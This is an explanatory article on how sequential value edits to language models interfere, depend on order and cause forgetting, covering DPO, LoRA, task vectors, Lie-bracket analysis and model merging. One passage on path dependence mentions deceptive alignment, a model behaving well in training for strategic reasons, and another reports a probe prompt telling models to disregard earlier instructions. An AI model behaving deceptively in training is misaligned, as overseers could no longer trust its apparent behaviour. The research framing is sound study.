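# Path dependence and interference when a model's values are edited in sequence

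## What a value edit is and how a series of edits can go wrong

A value edit is a change to a language model intended to alter what it tends to prefer, refuse or prioritise. A factual edit is narrower and changes one association, such as who holds an office. Companies that build AI assistants make value edits routinely, and usually make more than one. A company might make its assistant more honest in spring, kinder in summer and more cautious in autumn, each time starting from the model it released last. The assistant at the end of the year may not have all three traits, because the kindness training may have undone some of the honesty. A different order of edits might also have produced a different assistant, and a dozen such rounds might damage unrelated abilities such as long division. Researchers have made thousands of factual edits in sequence and seen models collapse. The series of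 value edits they have tested are far shorter, often two or three steps, so much of the thinking about long series is extrapolation.

### Weights, fine-tuning, DPO and LoRA

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how probable the model makes each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the model predicts that text well. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), explains that a pretrained model can continue a passage but is poor at following instructions or holding a conversation. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of data. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, which makes those answers more probable.

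Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses comparisons instead. Each training item holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. For an honesty edit, the prompt might be a user asking for an opinion on a weak business plan; the preferred response points out the hole in it and the rejected one flatters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train the model to minimise the average over all pairs of

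$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives them under a frozen reference model (normally the same model before this round of training), $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, and it falls as that gap grows wider than it was in the reference model. So the honest answer can become less probable, as long as the flattering one drops faster. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method with the same aim, first fits a separate reward model to people's comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it.

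Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA; Hu et al., 2021) freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to each chosen matrix, giving $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices and $\gamma$ is a constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 addition has about 131,000 numbers to learn, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets but falls behind once the data exceed what the small matrices can hold.

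### Four ways to edit a disposition

Preference training, by DPO or reinforcement learning, is the standard way to edit a model's values. The developer collects thousands of comparisons between responses and hopes the model learns the pattern behind them.

Locate-then-edit methods are far more local. They find the weight matrix that stores an association and change it by a formula. ROME, the best-known early example, treats the matrix as a lookup table. An input pattern called the key vector stands for the subject, and the matrix turns it into an output vector that carries the stored response. Adding a rank-one matrix changes the output for that key, so that a model which placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris now places it in Rome. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) apply the same methods to moral judgments. One of their more than 1,200 templates takes the phrase "Confessing to a mistake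 demonstrates" and changes the model's completion from "accountability" to "self-incrimination". They chose unconventional judgments to make the test hard. It is debatable whether this amounts to a value edit, because a model could finish that sentence in the new way and still admit its own mistakes as before.

A task vector is a model's fine-tuned weights minus its starting weights, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. A developer can scale the vector and add it to a model with the same architecture, or subtract it to weaken a behaviour. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted the task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.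 Fine-tuning on polite comments instead reduced the toxic share only to 1.8%.

Steering vectors change a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, and leave its weights unchanged. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite, keep the responses that a judge model rates as successful, average the activations for each set and take the difference. Adding a scaled copy of this difference at one layer while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Switching the vector off restores the original model, so steering cannot build up damage in the weights, but two steering vectors active at once can still interfere with each other.

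### One after another, all at once, or from scratch

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, and $H$, $K$ and $C$ are the honesty, kindness and caution edits, each a procedure that takes a model and returns a changed one. Sequential editing gives $C(K(H(\theta_0)))$. Batch editing computes all the changes from $\theta_0$ and applies them together. The simplest case is adding three task vectors to the original weights. Joint retraining also starts from $\theta_0$ but trains on a mix of the honesty, kindness and caution data, so one loss covers all three goals. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe this combined loss as the ideal for continual learning, the study of training on one task after another. A sequential learner has to approximate it without access to most of the earlier data.

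Developers edit sequentially because preference data arrive in instalments and starting again is expensive, as Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. In their set-up, each DPO stage starts from the model the previous stage produced and uses a frozen copy of it as the reference. If a company trains an assistant for honesty and then for kindness, the honest model is the reference during the kindness stage, but the loss contains no term for honesty. The reference keeps the new model close to the honest one only as far as the kindness examples happen to reveal differences between the two.

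### Four things that can go wrong

Suppose the company scores honesty by the share of test conversations in which the assistant tells the user an unwelcome truth, scores kindness in a similar way, and tracks general ability with exams in mathematics and reading. (The scores for this assistant are invented.)

*Interference* means that one edit changes the effect of another. For example, kindness training might add 20 points of kindness to the original model but only 10 to a model already trained to be honest. Interference can also help, as it would if the honest model gained 30 points.

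*Order dependence*, or non-commutativity, means that the same edits in a different order give a different model: $K(H(\theta_0)) \neq H(K(\theta_0))$. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives one reason to expect this. Some methods train the model on its own outputs, so an earlier stage changes the next stage's data as well as its starting weights.

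*Forgetting* is the loss of an earlier edit's effect after later training. For example, the model's honesty score rises from 50 to 70 after the company trains it for honesty, then falls to 58 after the company trains it for caution.

*Capability erosion* is a loss of general ability that no edit targeted, such as a falling mathematics score.

These problems overlap in practice, but a developer can encounter each without the others. Suppose honesty and kindness are added as two task vectors. Their sum is the same in either order, which rules out order dependence. They can still interfere, because behaviour does not change linearly with the weights. The kindness vector might raise kindness by 20 points alone but by only 10 when combined with the honesty vector. If the developer adds honesty first, the kindness edit appears to have worked poorly, and nothing appears to have been forgotten. If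 the developer adds kindness first, the 20-point gain later shrinks by half, which counts as forgetting even though the final weights are the same.

Forgetting can happen without a second value edit. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach small models to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. The reward had nothing to do with refusals, yet the rate at which one of the models refused harmful requests fell by 16.9 percentage points.

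Order dependence is harder to isolate because it always involves some interaction between the edits, in which at least one changes what the other does to the weights. That interaction may not affect the traits the company measures. For example, both orders might produce the full 20-point gains in honesty and in kindness, with the gains lasting and the exam scores unchanged, while only one order produces an assistant that hedges every answer about tax.

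Capability erosion can begin with the first edit in a series. Researchers call the loss of other abilities caused by preference training the alignment tax. A lower score may not mean that the model has lost knowledge, however. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work on "spurious forgetting", in which the model keeps the underlying knowledge but can no longer apply it properly to the task. Further training can reverse this. Changing a model's values also need not reduce its abilities. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from two groups, varying one group's share from none to all. General performance did not change systematically with that share, although the training itself could affect it.

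### Path dependence

In 2022 alignment researchers used "path dependence" more broadly, to mean the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training process. They were worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training for strategic reasons, and wanted to know whether they could predict it from the training goal alone. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Evan Hubinger described two extremes. Under high path dependence, different training runs can produce very different models, so predicting the outcome requires reasoning about what the model learns first and what that makes easy to learn next. Under low path dependence, similar training processes all arrive at essentially the same simple solution.

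Hubinger had evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of BERT, an early language model, sometimes generalised quite differently after fine-tuning on exactly the same data. Grokking suggested low path dependence: a network training on arithmetic makes little progress for a long time, then settles on the exact algorithm, and the earlier period seems to leave no trace. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and allowed for a continuum between the two. The term also covers separate properties, including how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one and how well one run predicts another. Using a single scale from low to high assumes that these two trade off, so that when a half-trained model predicts the finished one well, one run predicts another poorly. The researchers who framed the question left open whether that is so.

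Path dependence is broader than order dependence because a company could apply the same edits in the same order twice and still get two different assistants. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as how the examples are shuffled. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each pairing of model and dataset, with only the seed changing. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A difference between two edit orders therefore means little unless it exceeds the difference between two seeds. Seeds may matter less in larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of models pretrained from different seeds drift apart and then slowly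 converge again, faster in larger models and never in the smaller ones. However, they compared next-token predictions, and two models can agree on nearly all ordinary text while differing on the few prompts that reveal their values.

Early training matters too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for some traits, including "evil", after 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and those directions still steered the finished assistant. But if every training run forms much the same directions, their persistence is not evidence that a different start would have produced a different model. The result broadly held in a second model trained on different data, which fits that possibility.

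If path dependence is low, a list of edits such as "honest, then kind, then cautious" describes the resulting assistant fairly well. If it is high, two companies could apply identical lists of edits and get models that behave differently, or that behave alike until the next round of training. Lu and colleagues deliberately produced models that behaved alike until further training. They took copies of one partly pretrained model with a billion parameters, trained each on a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining text, and then fine-tuned them all identically. The copies scored within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and capability. Identical DPO, aimed at helpfulness, then lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the copy trained last on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the copy trained last on safety material. In a further test, two copies were trained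 on the same safety material and the same web text in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal by an average of about 21 points when the safety material came last and about 36 points when it came first.

Those are small models, and the effect shrinks with longer pretraining. The safety text's advantage was 9.1 points when the copies split off after 49 billion tokens, but only about half a point when they split off after 4 trillion. This 500-million-token stretch would therefore probably matter little for a heavily pretrained model.

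Training stages after pretraining also leave traces. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that all leaned Democratic after two stages but had leaned differently after the first. When a prompt told the models to disregard earlier instructions and give the Republican answer, those that had begun neutral switched on 39% of questions, and those that had leaned Democratic all along switched on 14%. Models that had begun Republican switched on only 2%, which makes them look the most settled. Yet scaling back the last weight update flipped 59% of their answers, against 1% for the models that had always leaned Democratic. Part of that difference is expected, because undoing the last stage moves a model back towards its first preference. Further training towards the Republican answers is a fairer test. It flipped 37% of answers in models that had begun Republican and 26% in those that had always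 leaned Democratic. For models that had been through three stages, the figures were 83% and 28%. Any agreement score above 0.6 counted as Democratic, so some of the difference may come from how strongly each model leaned.

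## Why the order of two edits matters

Liu and colleagues' Llama models kept traces of an earlier political leaning after later training had reversed it. The simplest case in which training history leaves a trace has two small training steps, one for each of two goals. A few lines of calculus give the difference between the results of the two orders.

### One training step for each goal

Let $L_A$ be the loss for goal A, say honesty, and $L_B$ the loss for goal B, say kindness. The gradient $g_A$ lists how fast $L_A$ rises as each weight increases. A training step on A moves the weights $\theta$ a little in the opposite direction, to $\theta - \eta g_A$, where the step size $\eta$ (the learning rate) is a small number such as 0.001.

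The Hessian $H_A$ is a table of how each entry of the loss gradient changes as each weight changes. Multiplying it by a small change in the weights gives the resulting change in the gradient.

Suppose a developer starts from weights $\theta_0$, takes one step for honesty and then one for kindness. The kindness step depends on the slope of the kindness loss at the new weights. The honesty step has moved the weights by $-\eta g_A$, so the kindness gradient has changed from $g_B$ to roughly $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. Adding up the two steps gives

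$$\theta_{AB} = \theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A + O(\eta^3)$$

where every gradient and Hessian is the one at $\theta_0$, and $O(\eta^3)$ stands for leftover terms that shrink at least as fast as the cube of the step size. Kindness first gives the same expression with $H_A g_B$ in place of $H_B g_A$. The terms proportional to $\eta$ are identical, so they cancel when one result is subtracted from the other:

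$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} = \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B) + O(\eta^3)$$

The part in parentheses is the Lie bracket of the two training directions. Each training direction is like a map with an arrow at every point showing which way to travel. If two travellers start at the same point and briefly follow the two maps in opposite orders, the Lie bracket measures how far apart they end up. Because of the factor $\eta^2$, halving the step size cuts the gap to about a quarter.

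Dherin (2023) brought this bracket into the study of continual learning in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis*. If the bracket is zero everywhere, training continuously on one goal and then the other gives the same model in either order. Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025) point out in *Commute Your Domains* that only the amount of training on each dataset would then matter. They do not expect this in practice, because a model that trains on a new task usually gets worse at the old one.

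The bracket is zero if the two goals depend on entirely separate weights, because a step for one then does not change the other's gradient. It is also zero if the two goals are the same. But it can be nonzero even when the two gradients do not conflict, as a small example shows.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, both starting at 0. Goal A is $x = 1$, with loss $L_A = \frac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$. Goal B is $x + y = 0$, with loss $L_B = \frac{1}{2}(x+y)^2$. The step size is 0.1.

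At the start, A's gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so a step for A moves the model to $(0.1, 0)$. B's gradient there is $(0.1, 0.1)$, and a step for B moves the model to $(0.09, -0.01)$. If the step for B comes first, it changes nothing because $x$ and $y$ already sum to zero, and the step for A then moves the model to $(0.1, 0)$. The first result minus the second is $(-0.01, -0.01)$. The formula gives the same difference, since $H_B g_A$ is $(-1, -1)$, $H_A g_B$ is zero and $\eta^2$ is 0.01. The formula is exact here because both losses have constant Hessians.

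The order of the two edits matters even though their gradients don't conflict at the start. B's gradient is zero because the model has already reached goal B. The step for A moves the model away from that goal, and a step for B can repair the damage only if it comes afterwards. For example, training an already kind assistant for honesty could make it less kind, and kindness training could correct this only if it came after the honesty training.

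Now suppose the developer trains on each goal until its loss stops falling. Training for A changes only $x$ and takes the model to $(1, 0)$. Training for B then lowers $x$ and $y$ by equal amounts until they sum to zero, at $(0.5, -0.5)$. In the opposite order, training for B changes nothing, and training for A then takes the model to $(1, 0)$.

| Order | After one step each | After full training on each | Final loss on A | Final loss on B |
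|---|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | (0.09, −0.01) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.125 | 0 |
| B then A | (0.1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

Either way, the model ends up failing the goal that came first. Yet the two goals are compatible, because the point $(1, -1)$ satisfies both. Training on the sum of the two losses would reach that point, and so would alternating between the two edits. Another round of A and then B moves the model from $(0.5, -0.5)$ to $(0.75, -0.75)$, and the next moves it to $(0.875, -0.875)$. Each round halves the remaining distance, and alternating converges to $(1, -1)$ whichever edit comes first.

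Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, for linear models with more weights than they need to fit each task. Training such a model fully on a task moves its weights to the nearest values that solve the task. If some set of weights solves every task, training never moves the model further from those weights, and cycling through the tasks drives forgetting towards zero.

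The speed of convergence depends on the angle between the two sets of solutions. In the example, these are the lines $x = 1$ and $x + y = 0$, which meet at 45 degrees. Evron and colleagues found that intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after a single pass. After many passes, nearly parallel sets cause the most forgetting, because each round of training moves the model only slightly closer to the point where the lines meet.

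The result depends on some set of weights fitting both datasets. If the honesty data and the kindness data train the model toward opposite answers to the same prompt, no weights fit both perfectly, and alternating would pull the model back and forth. Even when the goals are compatible, the developer has to keep the old data, both for alternating and for replay, which mixes earlier examples into later training.

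### Predicting the better order

A company cares less about the distance between two sets of weights than about which order gives the better assistant. Let $L_E$ be the loss on some target, such as a set of held-out conversations, and let $b$ be the Lie bracket. To leading order, the difference in target loss is

$$L_E(\theta_{AB}) - L_E(\theta_{BA}) \approx \eta^2\, g_E \cdot b$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive score means that B should come first. Rukhovich and colleagues had used this score to analyse training on several domains, and Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, turned it into a method for choosing an order before running either one.

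Sweeney's main change was to take the target's gradient at $\theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B)$, close to where both orders end up, instead of at the starting point. In the two-weight example, suppose the target is goal B. B's gradient is zero at the start, so the simpler score is zero and favours neither order. The adjusted score is −0.002, close to the true difference of −0.0018, and correctly favours training on B last.

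Each of Sweeney's trials used two source datasets and a target dataset. Sweeney computed the score once from the starting model, then trained the model in both orders and checked which gave the lower loss on held-out target data. With one step per source, the score correctly predicted the better order in 98.1% of 480 trials for instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on examples of following instructions) and 98.9% of 356 trials for DPO. With twenty steps per source, accuracy fell to 73.1% for instruction tuning and 72.2% for DPO, compared with 50% for random guessing.

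Those tests used the model Qwen2.5-1.5B. For longer runs, Sweeney used Llama-3.2-1B and ordinary next-token prediction on different kinds of text. Over 1,020 trials, accuracy fell from 93.0% at one step per source to 81.5% at twenty and 65.3% at fifty.

In these language-model tests, Sweeney trained only two weight matrices in the final layer, about 1–2% of the parameters. Training the same two matrices in each of Llama's last eight layers gave an accuracy of 80.9%. Two edits can interact in many more places when the method can change all the weights.

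The DPO result is also indirect evidence about values. Sweeney trained on parts of UltraFeedback, a collection of preference comparisons, divided by where the material came from rather than by values such as honesty and kindness, and measured loss rather than behaviour. The differences were sometimes tiny, too. On Llama with a step size of 0.001, the two orders differed in loss by only about 0.0003 on average. Raising the step size tenfold, from 0.0003 to 0.003, increased the average difference about 165-fold, compared with the hundredfold increase expected under the $\eta^2$ rule.

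Still, the bracket captures information that gradient similarity alone misses. On Llama, finishing with the dataset whose gradient was most similar to the target's gave the better order 77.5% of the time, against 93.6% for the bracket in the same test. Pairwise scores can also be combined to order more than two edits. Sweeney's method found the best of the six possible orders of three datasets in 175 of 200 trials. A dozen edits have about 479 million possible orders, far too many to try. Sweeney suggests making the target an ability the developer wants to protect, such as mathematics, so that the developer could choose the order that damages it least.

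### Forgetting as an order effect

Dherin conjectured that a nonzero bracket might be linked to catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of old skills during new training, but ran no experiments. Kwapong tested the idea on small image classifiers in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026). Kwapong split each of three standard image collections into five tasks, such as telling the digit 0 from the digit 1, and trained networks on one task and then another.

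Kwapong measured forgetting as the rise in task A's test loss after the network learned task B. The order gap was the difference in A's loss between a network trained on A then B and one trained on B then A. The two measures were nearly equal in size and ranked the runs almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 (1 means a perfect match).

This is partly true by construction, as Kwapong acknowledges. A network that learns A last ends up about as good at A as one that has just learned A alone, so both measures compare the damaged network with nearly the same baseline. In the two-weight example, training on B after A raises A's loss from 0 to 0.125, and the order gap on A is also 0.125. The match is useful mainly because a method that predicts order effects should also predict forgetting, at least for goals that the model learned well.

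Kwapong then tried to predict forgetting without keeping A's data. After training on A, Kwapong stored the weights, A's gradient and the 20 most important directions of its Hessian. These were enough to estimate the size of the bracket during about the first 5% of training on B. For comparison, Kwapong used the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that discourages changes to weights that mattered to the old task.

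The stored bracket predicted forgetting well when forgetting was slow, with an average accuracy loss of about 1%. Its rank correlation with eventual forgetting was 0.70 to 0.81 on the three image collections, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 for the EWC penalty. It did at least somewhat better than retesting the network on A's own data on two of the three collections, and tied on the third. Kwapong suggests this is probably because slow forgetting has barely begun that early in training, so the loss on A has hardly moved, whereas the bracket measures a rate of change.

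When forgetting was fast, the weights soon moved so far that the stored summary no longer described A's loss around their new values. In those cases, the EWC penalty did better on two collections and about equally well on the third. Storing 50 or 100 directions instead of 20 barely helped.

The bracket failed to predict forgetting in a small network that had only half learned its tasks and reached 78% accuracy. In the slow-forgetting setting, its correlation with forgetting was −0.12. A network built on pretrained features reached 97% accuracy on the same images, and the correlation rose to 0.76. The difference comes from how much of A's gradient remains when training on A stops. In the well-learned slow cases, the remaining gradient was 4–7% as large as B's, so most of the damage came from curvature, which the bracket captures. In the half-learned case, it was 94% as large, so training on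 B could directly increase A's loss.

A company could check this condition for a value edit by comparing the honesty loss's leftover gradient with the kindness loss's gradient before starting the kindness edit. If the company had stopped honesty training early, perhaps to protect other abilities, the honesty edit might well count as half learned. In longer runs of five tasks with slow forgetting, Kwapong's stored bracket beat the EWC penalty on two collections and tied on the third, but it became less accurate on two of the three as the summaries aged. All these results come from small networks, and nobody yet knows how well they carry over to language models.

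### Many steps

The formula describes one small step per goal, but a preference-training stage can take hundreds. With $k$ steps per goal, reversing the order means moving each of the $k$ steps for A past each of the $k$ steps for B. That takes $k^2$ swaps, so to leading order the gap is $k^2$ times as large.

That approximation soon becomes inaccurate. In the two-weight example, it gives a gap of $(-4, -4)$ after 20 steps per goal, but the real gap is about $(-0.43, -0.43)$. The estimate is about nine times too large, though its direction is still right because training on B always moves this model along the same diagonal. In a neural network, the Hessians change during training, so the direction drifts as well. Sweeney's accuracy falls between one step and fifty, as one would expect from such a drift.

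### Optimisers with memory

The derivation also assumes that each step depends only on the current gradient, but developers normally train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) showed that this memory can make the order gap proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$. When $\eta$ is 0.001, this removes a thousandfold reduction in the gap.

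Momentum is the simplest form of optimizer memory. At a common setting, each new gradient enters the running average at one tenth of its strength and continues to affect later steps. Over a run of 16 steps, the first gradient delivers about 81% of its total effect before the run ends, while the last delivers only 10%. An example's influence therefore depends on when it appears, and the terms proportional to $\eta$ no longer cancel.

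For two separate value edits, this effect occurs only if AdamW's memory of past gradients carries over from the first edit to the second. If the developer clears that memory between edits, each edit weights its own gradients the same way regardless of which comes first. The terms proportional to $\eta$ then cancel again, leaving a gap of order $\eta^2$ with a different bracket, based on AdamW's steps. The random order of the examples within each edit still matters.

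Sweeney measured how much the order of training data matters by training Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random shuffles for each. At the highest learning rate, 43.7% of comparisons between one shuffle of each mixture gave the opposite result from comparing the averages. By Sweeney's formula, a reliable comparison would need about 8 shuffles per mixture at the lowest learning rate and more than 170 at the highest.

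The method for predicting the better order also fails when the optimiser has memory, at least in its original form. Sweeney's high scores came from plain gradient steps. With AdamW on Llama, the same bracket correctly predicted the better order in 47.7% of trials at five steps per source, 57.1% at twenty and 46.7% at fifty. A version that partly accounted for AdamW's memory reached 59.6% at ten steps.

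### Predictions that depend on the sample

Even with plain gradient steps, the bracket may poorly predict the order gap when a model trains on new examples. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, studied pairs of language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review and answering yes-or-no questions. They calculated the order gap from the formula and also measured it by taking the steps in both orders. When the calculation and the measurement used the same examples, the measured gap was typically within 1 or 2% of the calculated one.

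The step size at which the order gap reached 10% of the distance the model moved ranged from about 0.00002 to 0.05 across models and task pairs. Within a single model, sensitivity to order differed by up to 15 times between task pairs, so a step size that is safe for honesty and kindness may be unsafe for honesty and caution. In 15 of 41 cases, order began to matter when the model had moved so little that the effect of a single update was still easy to predict, so testing each edit alone would not have revealed the problem.

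How much the order matters also depends on the training method. In the three models where Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, full fine-tuning was typically about four times as sensitive to order, and in one case 60 times.

The researchers' hardest test came closest to how a developer would use the method. They registered their predictions in advance, estimated the bracket from one set of examples, trained on a second and measured the effects on a third. The predicted and actual gaps pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.043, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they used the same examples for prediction and training, the similarity was 0.9987. However, in 73 of 120 cases the planned step size fell outside the allowed range, which made the overall result invalid under the researchers' own rules.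 The 0.043 comes from the other 47 cases.

In *Commutator Memory* (2026), Sweeney found more encouraging evidence by tracing the bracket's effect to particular output tokens. Brackets from separate batches of text shared 93–97% of their top 20 tokens, while random directions of the same size shared 35–49%. The two findings are compatible if the bracket's broad effect on outputs is stable but its exact direction in weight space is not. The researchers also trained different parts of the models. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko estimated each bracket from only 60 examples per task. A company with thousands of comparisons could average over many more, but it is not known whether that would be enough.

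In the token results for code and legal text, 9 of the 20 most affected tokens were digits. An average score over many kinds of text could easily hide an order effect that falls mostly on numbers.

### How long the trace lasts

The two orders leave a detectable difference in the weights, at least at first. In Sweeney's tests with one step per source, using the bracket to match two finished models to their training orders gave the correct answer in 66 of 72 cases. Subtracting the bracket term $\eta^2 b$ from a DPO-trained model also closed a median 77% of the gap in held-out loss between it and the model trained in the opposite order. This correction requires computing the bracket from the same batches used in training.

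Further training weakens the trace that the order of edits leaves in a model. Sweeney took pairs of Qwen-3-4B models that differed only in the order in which they were trained on two sources, then gave both models the same additional training on a third. Of 20 pairs, 18 began with a difference that pointed along the bracket. Among those, the median share of the difference remaining in that direction was 27% after four more updates, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. In some pairs the direction reversed.

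If value edits behave the same way, the order of two early edits might matter less as a company makes more edits. But the measurement covers only the original direction, so the two models could have stayed just as far apart in other directions. Sixteen updates on ordinary text are also very different from a dozen rounds of preference training.

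## When separately computed edits can be added together

The order of two training steps matters because the first step moves the weights from which the developer computes the second. A developer can avoid this by going back to the original model for every edit. In task arithmetic, a company computes one task vector for honesty, $\tau_A$, and one for kindness, $\tau_B$, from separate copies of $\theta_0$ and releases

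$$\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha_A\tau_A + \alpha_B\tau_B$$

where the coefficients $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ set the strength of each edit. Ilharco and colleagues found that such sums can produce one model that is good at every task, sometimes better than a model fine-tuned on a single task. Because order makes no difference to a sum, the company can also withdraw the honesty edit after adding others, by subtracting its vector.

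The edits can still interfere, and each one is now computed without taking the others into account. In the earlier two-weight example, with goals $x = 1$ and $x + y = 0$, full training on A gives the task vector $(1, 0)$. Full training on B gives $(0, 0)$, because the original model already meets that goal. Adding both vectors moves the model to $(1, 0)$, where the loss on B is 0.5. Training on A and then on B did better, with a loss of 0.125 on A and none on B, because the second edit could undo some of the damage from the first.

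The same trade-off appears in the formula for two small steps. Adding the steps gives $\theta_0 - \eta(g_A + g_B)$, which is the sequential result without its $\eta^2$ term. That term makes the result depend on order, but it also adjusts the second edit for the changes made by the first. Real task vectors come from many steps, but *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows that they behave approximately like gradients under standard assumptions.

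### The condition for no interference

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave a formal condition for adding task vectors without interference, which they called weight disentanglement. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, and let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the sets of inputs that belong to the two tasks. The model is disentangled if, for every choice of coefficients in some range,

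$$f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_A\tau_A+\alpha_B\tau_B)=\begin{cases} f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_A\tau_A) & \text{if } x\in D_A\\ f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_B\tau_B) & \text{if } x\in D_B\\ f(x;\theta_0) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So on each task's inputs, the merged model behaves exactly as it would if only that task's vector had been added. On all other inputs, it behaves like the original model.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight image-recognition tasks such as identifying cars and reading house numbers. They counted how often a prediction changed when they added a second task vector to the first. Changes were rare near the original weights but common when the coefficients were above 1. Adding all eight vectors raised the average accuracy of the smallest CLIP model from 48.4% to 71.4%, about three quarters of what eight separately tuned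 models achieved. For the largest model, the merged model reached 85.1%, or 89% of the separate models' accuracy.

This seems to depend on pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned randomly initialised copies of the smallest model, the copies averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, hardly better than an untrained one.

The definition assumes that the two tasks have no inputs in common. That is reasonable for cars and house numbers but not for honesty and kindness, which both matter when a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. If that prompt belongs to both sets, the merged model must respond exactly as both the model edited for honesty and the model edited for kindness would. Those two models presumably respond differently, so no weights could satisfy the condition. Merged personality vectors have the same problem, because a trait such as agreeableness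 can show in almost any reply. For values, a developer would need a weaker condition, such as requiring the merged model to score about as well on each trait as the model edited for that trait alone.

### The linearised model

The condition becomes much simpler if the model's output changes in proportion to its weights. For a small change $\tau$, a first-order approximation gives

$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+J(x)\cdot\tau$$

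where the Jacobian $J(x)$ lists how fast the output on $x$ rises as each weight increases. In this linearised model, the honesty vector leaves kindness inputs alone exactly when $J(x)\cdot\tau_A = 0$ for every $x$ in $D_B$. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, prove that this is equivalent to disentanglement on those inputs. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging*, turn it into a measure of interference by averaging the squared change:

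$$\mathcal{I}(\tau_A|B)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\left[(J(x)\cdot\tau_A)^2\right]=\tau_A^\top M_B\,\tau_A$$

Here $M_B$ is a matrix that describes how strongly each direction in weight space affects the output on B's inputs. An edit can be very large and still cause no interference if it changes only weights that don't affect that output.

Researchers had suggested that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning keeps models in this linear range. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by applying CLIP's ordinary task vectors to its linear approximation. The merged accuracy of the smallest model fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the nonlinear part contributed to accuracy. But the linear version kept a larger share of its single-task accuracy after merging, 82% against 77%. They then fine-tuned the linear approximation itself and reached a merged accuracy of 76.5%. Linearity therefore reduces interference,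 at least on these tasks, but it is not the reason task vectors can be added at all.

### Why orthogonal vectors help but guarantee nothing

Checking whether two task vectors are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero, is only a rough test for interference. Orthogonal edits seem to move the model in unrelated directions, but the linearised condition concerns the angle between one edit and the Jacobian on every input of the other task. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes roughly orthogonal task subspaces as the assumption on which successful addition relies.

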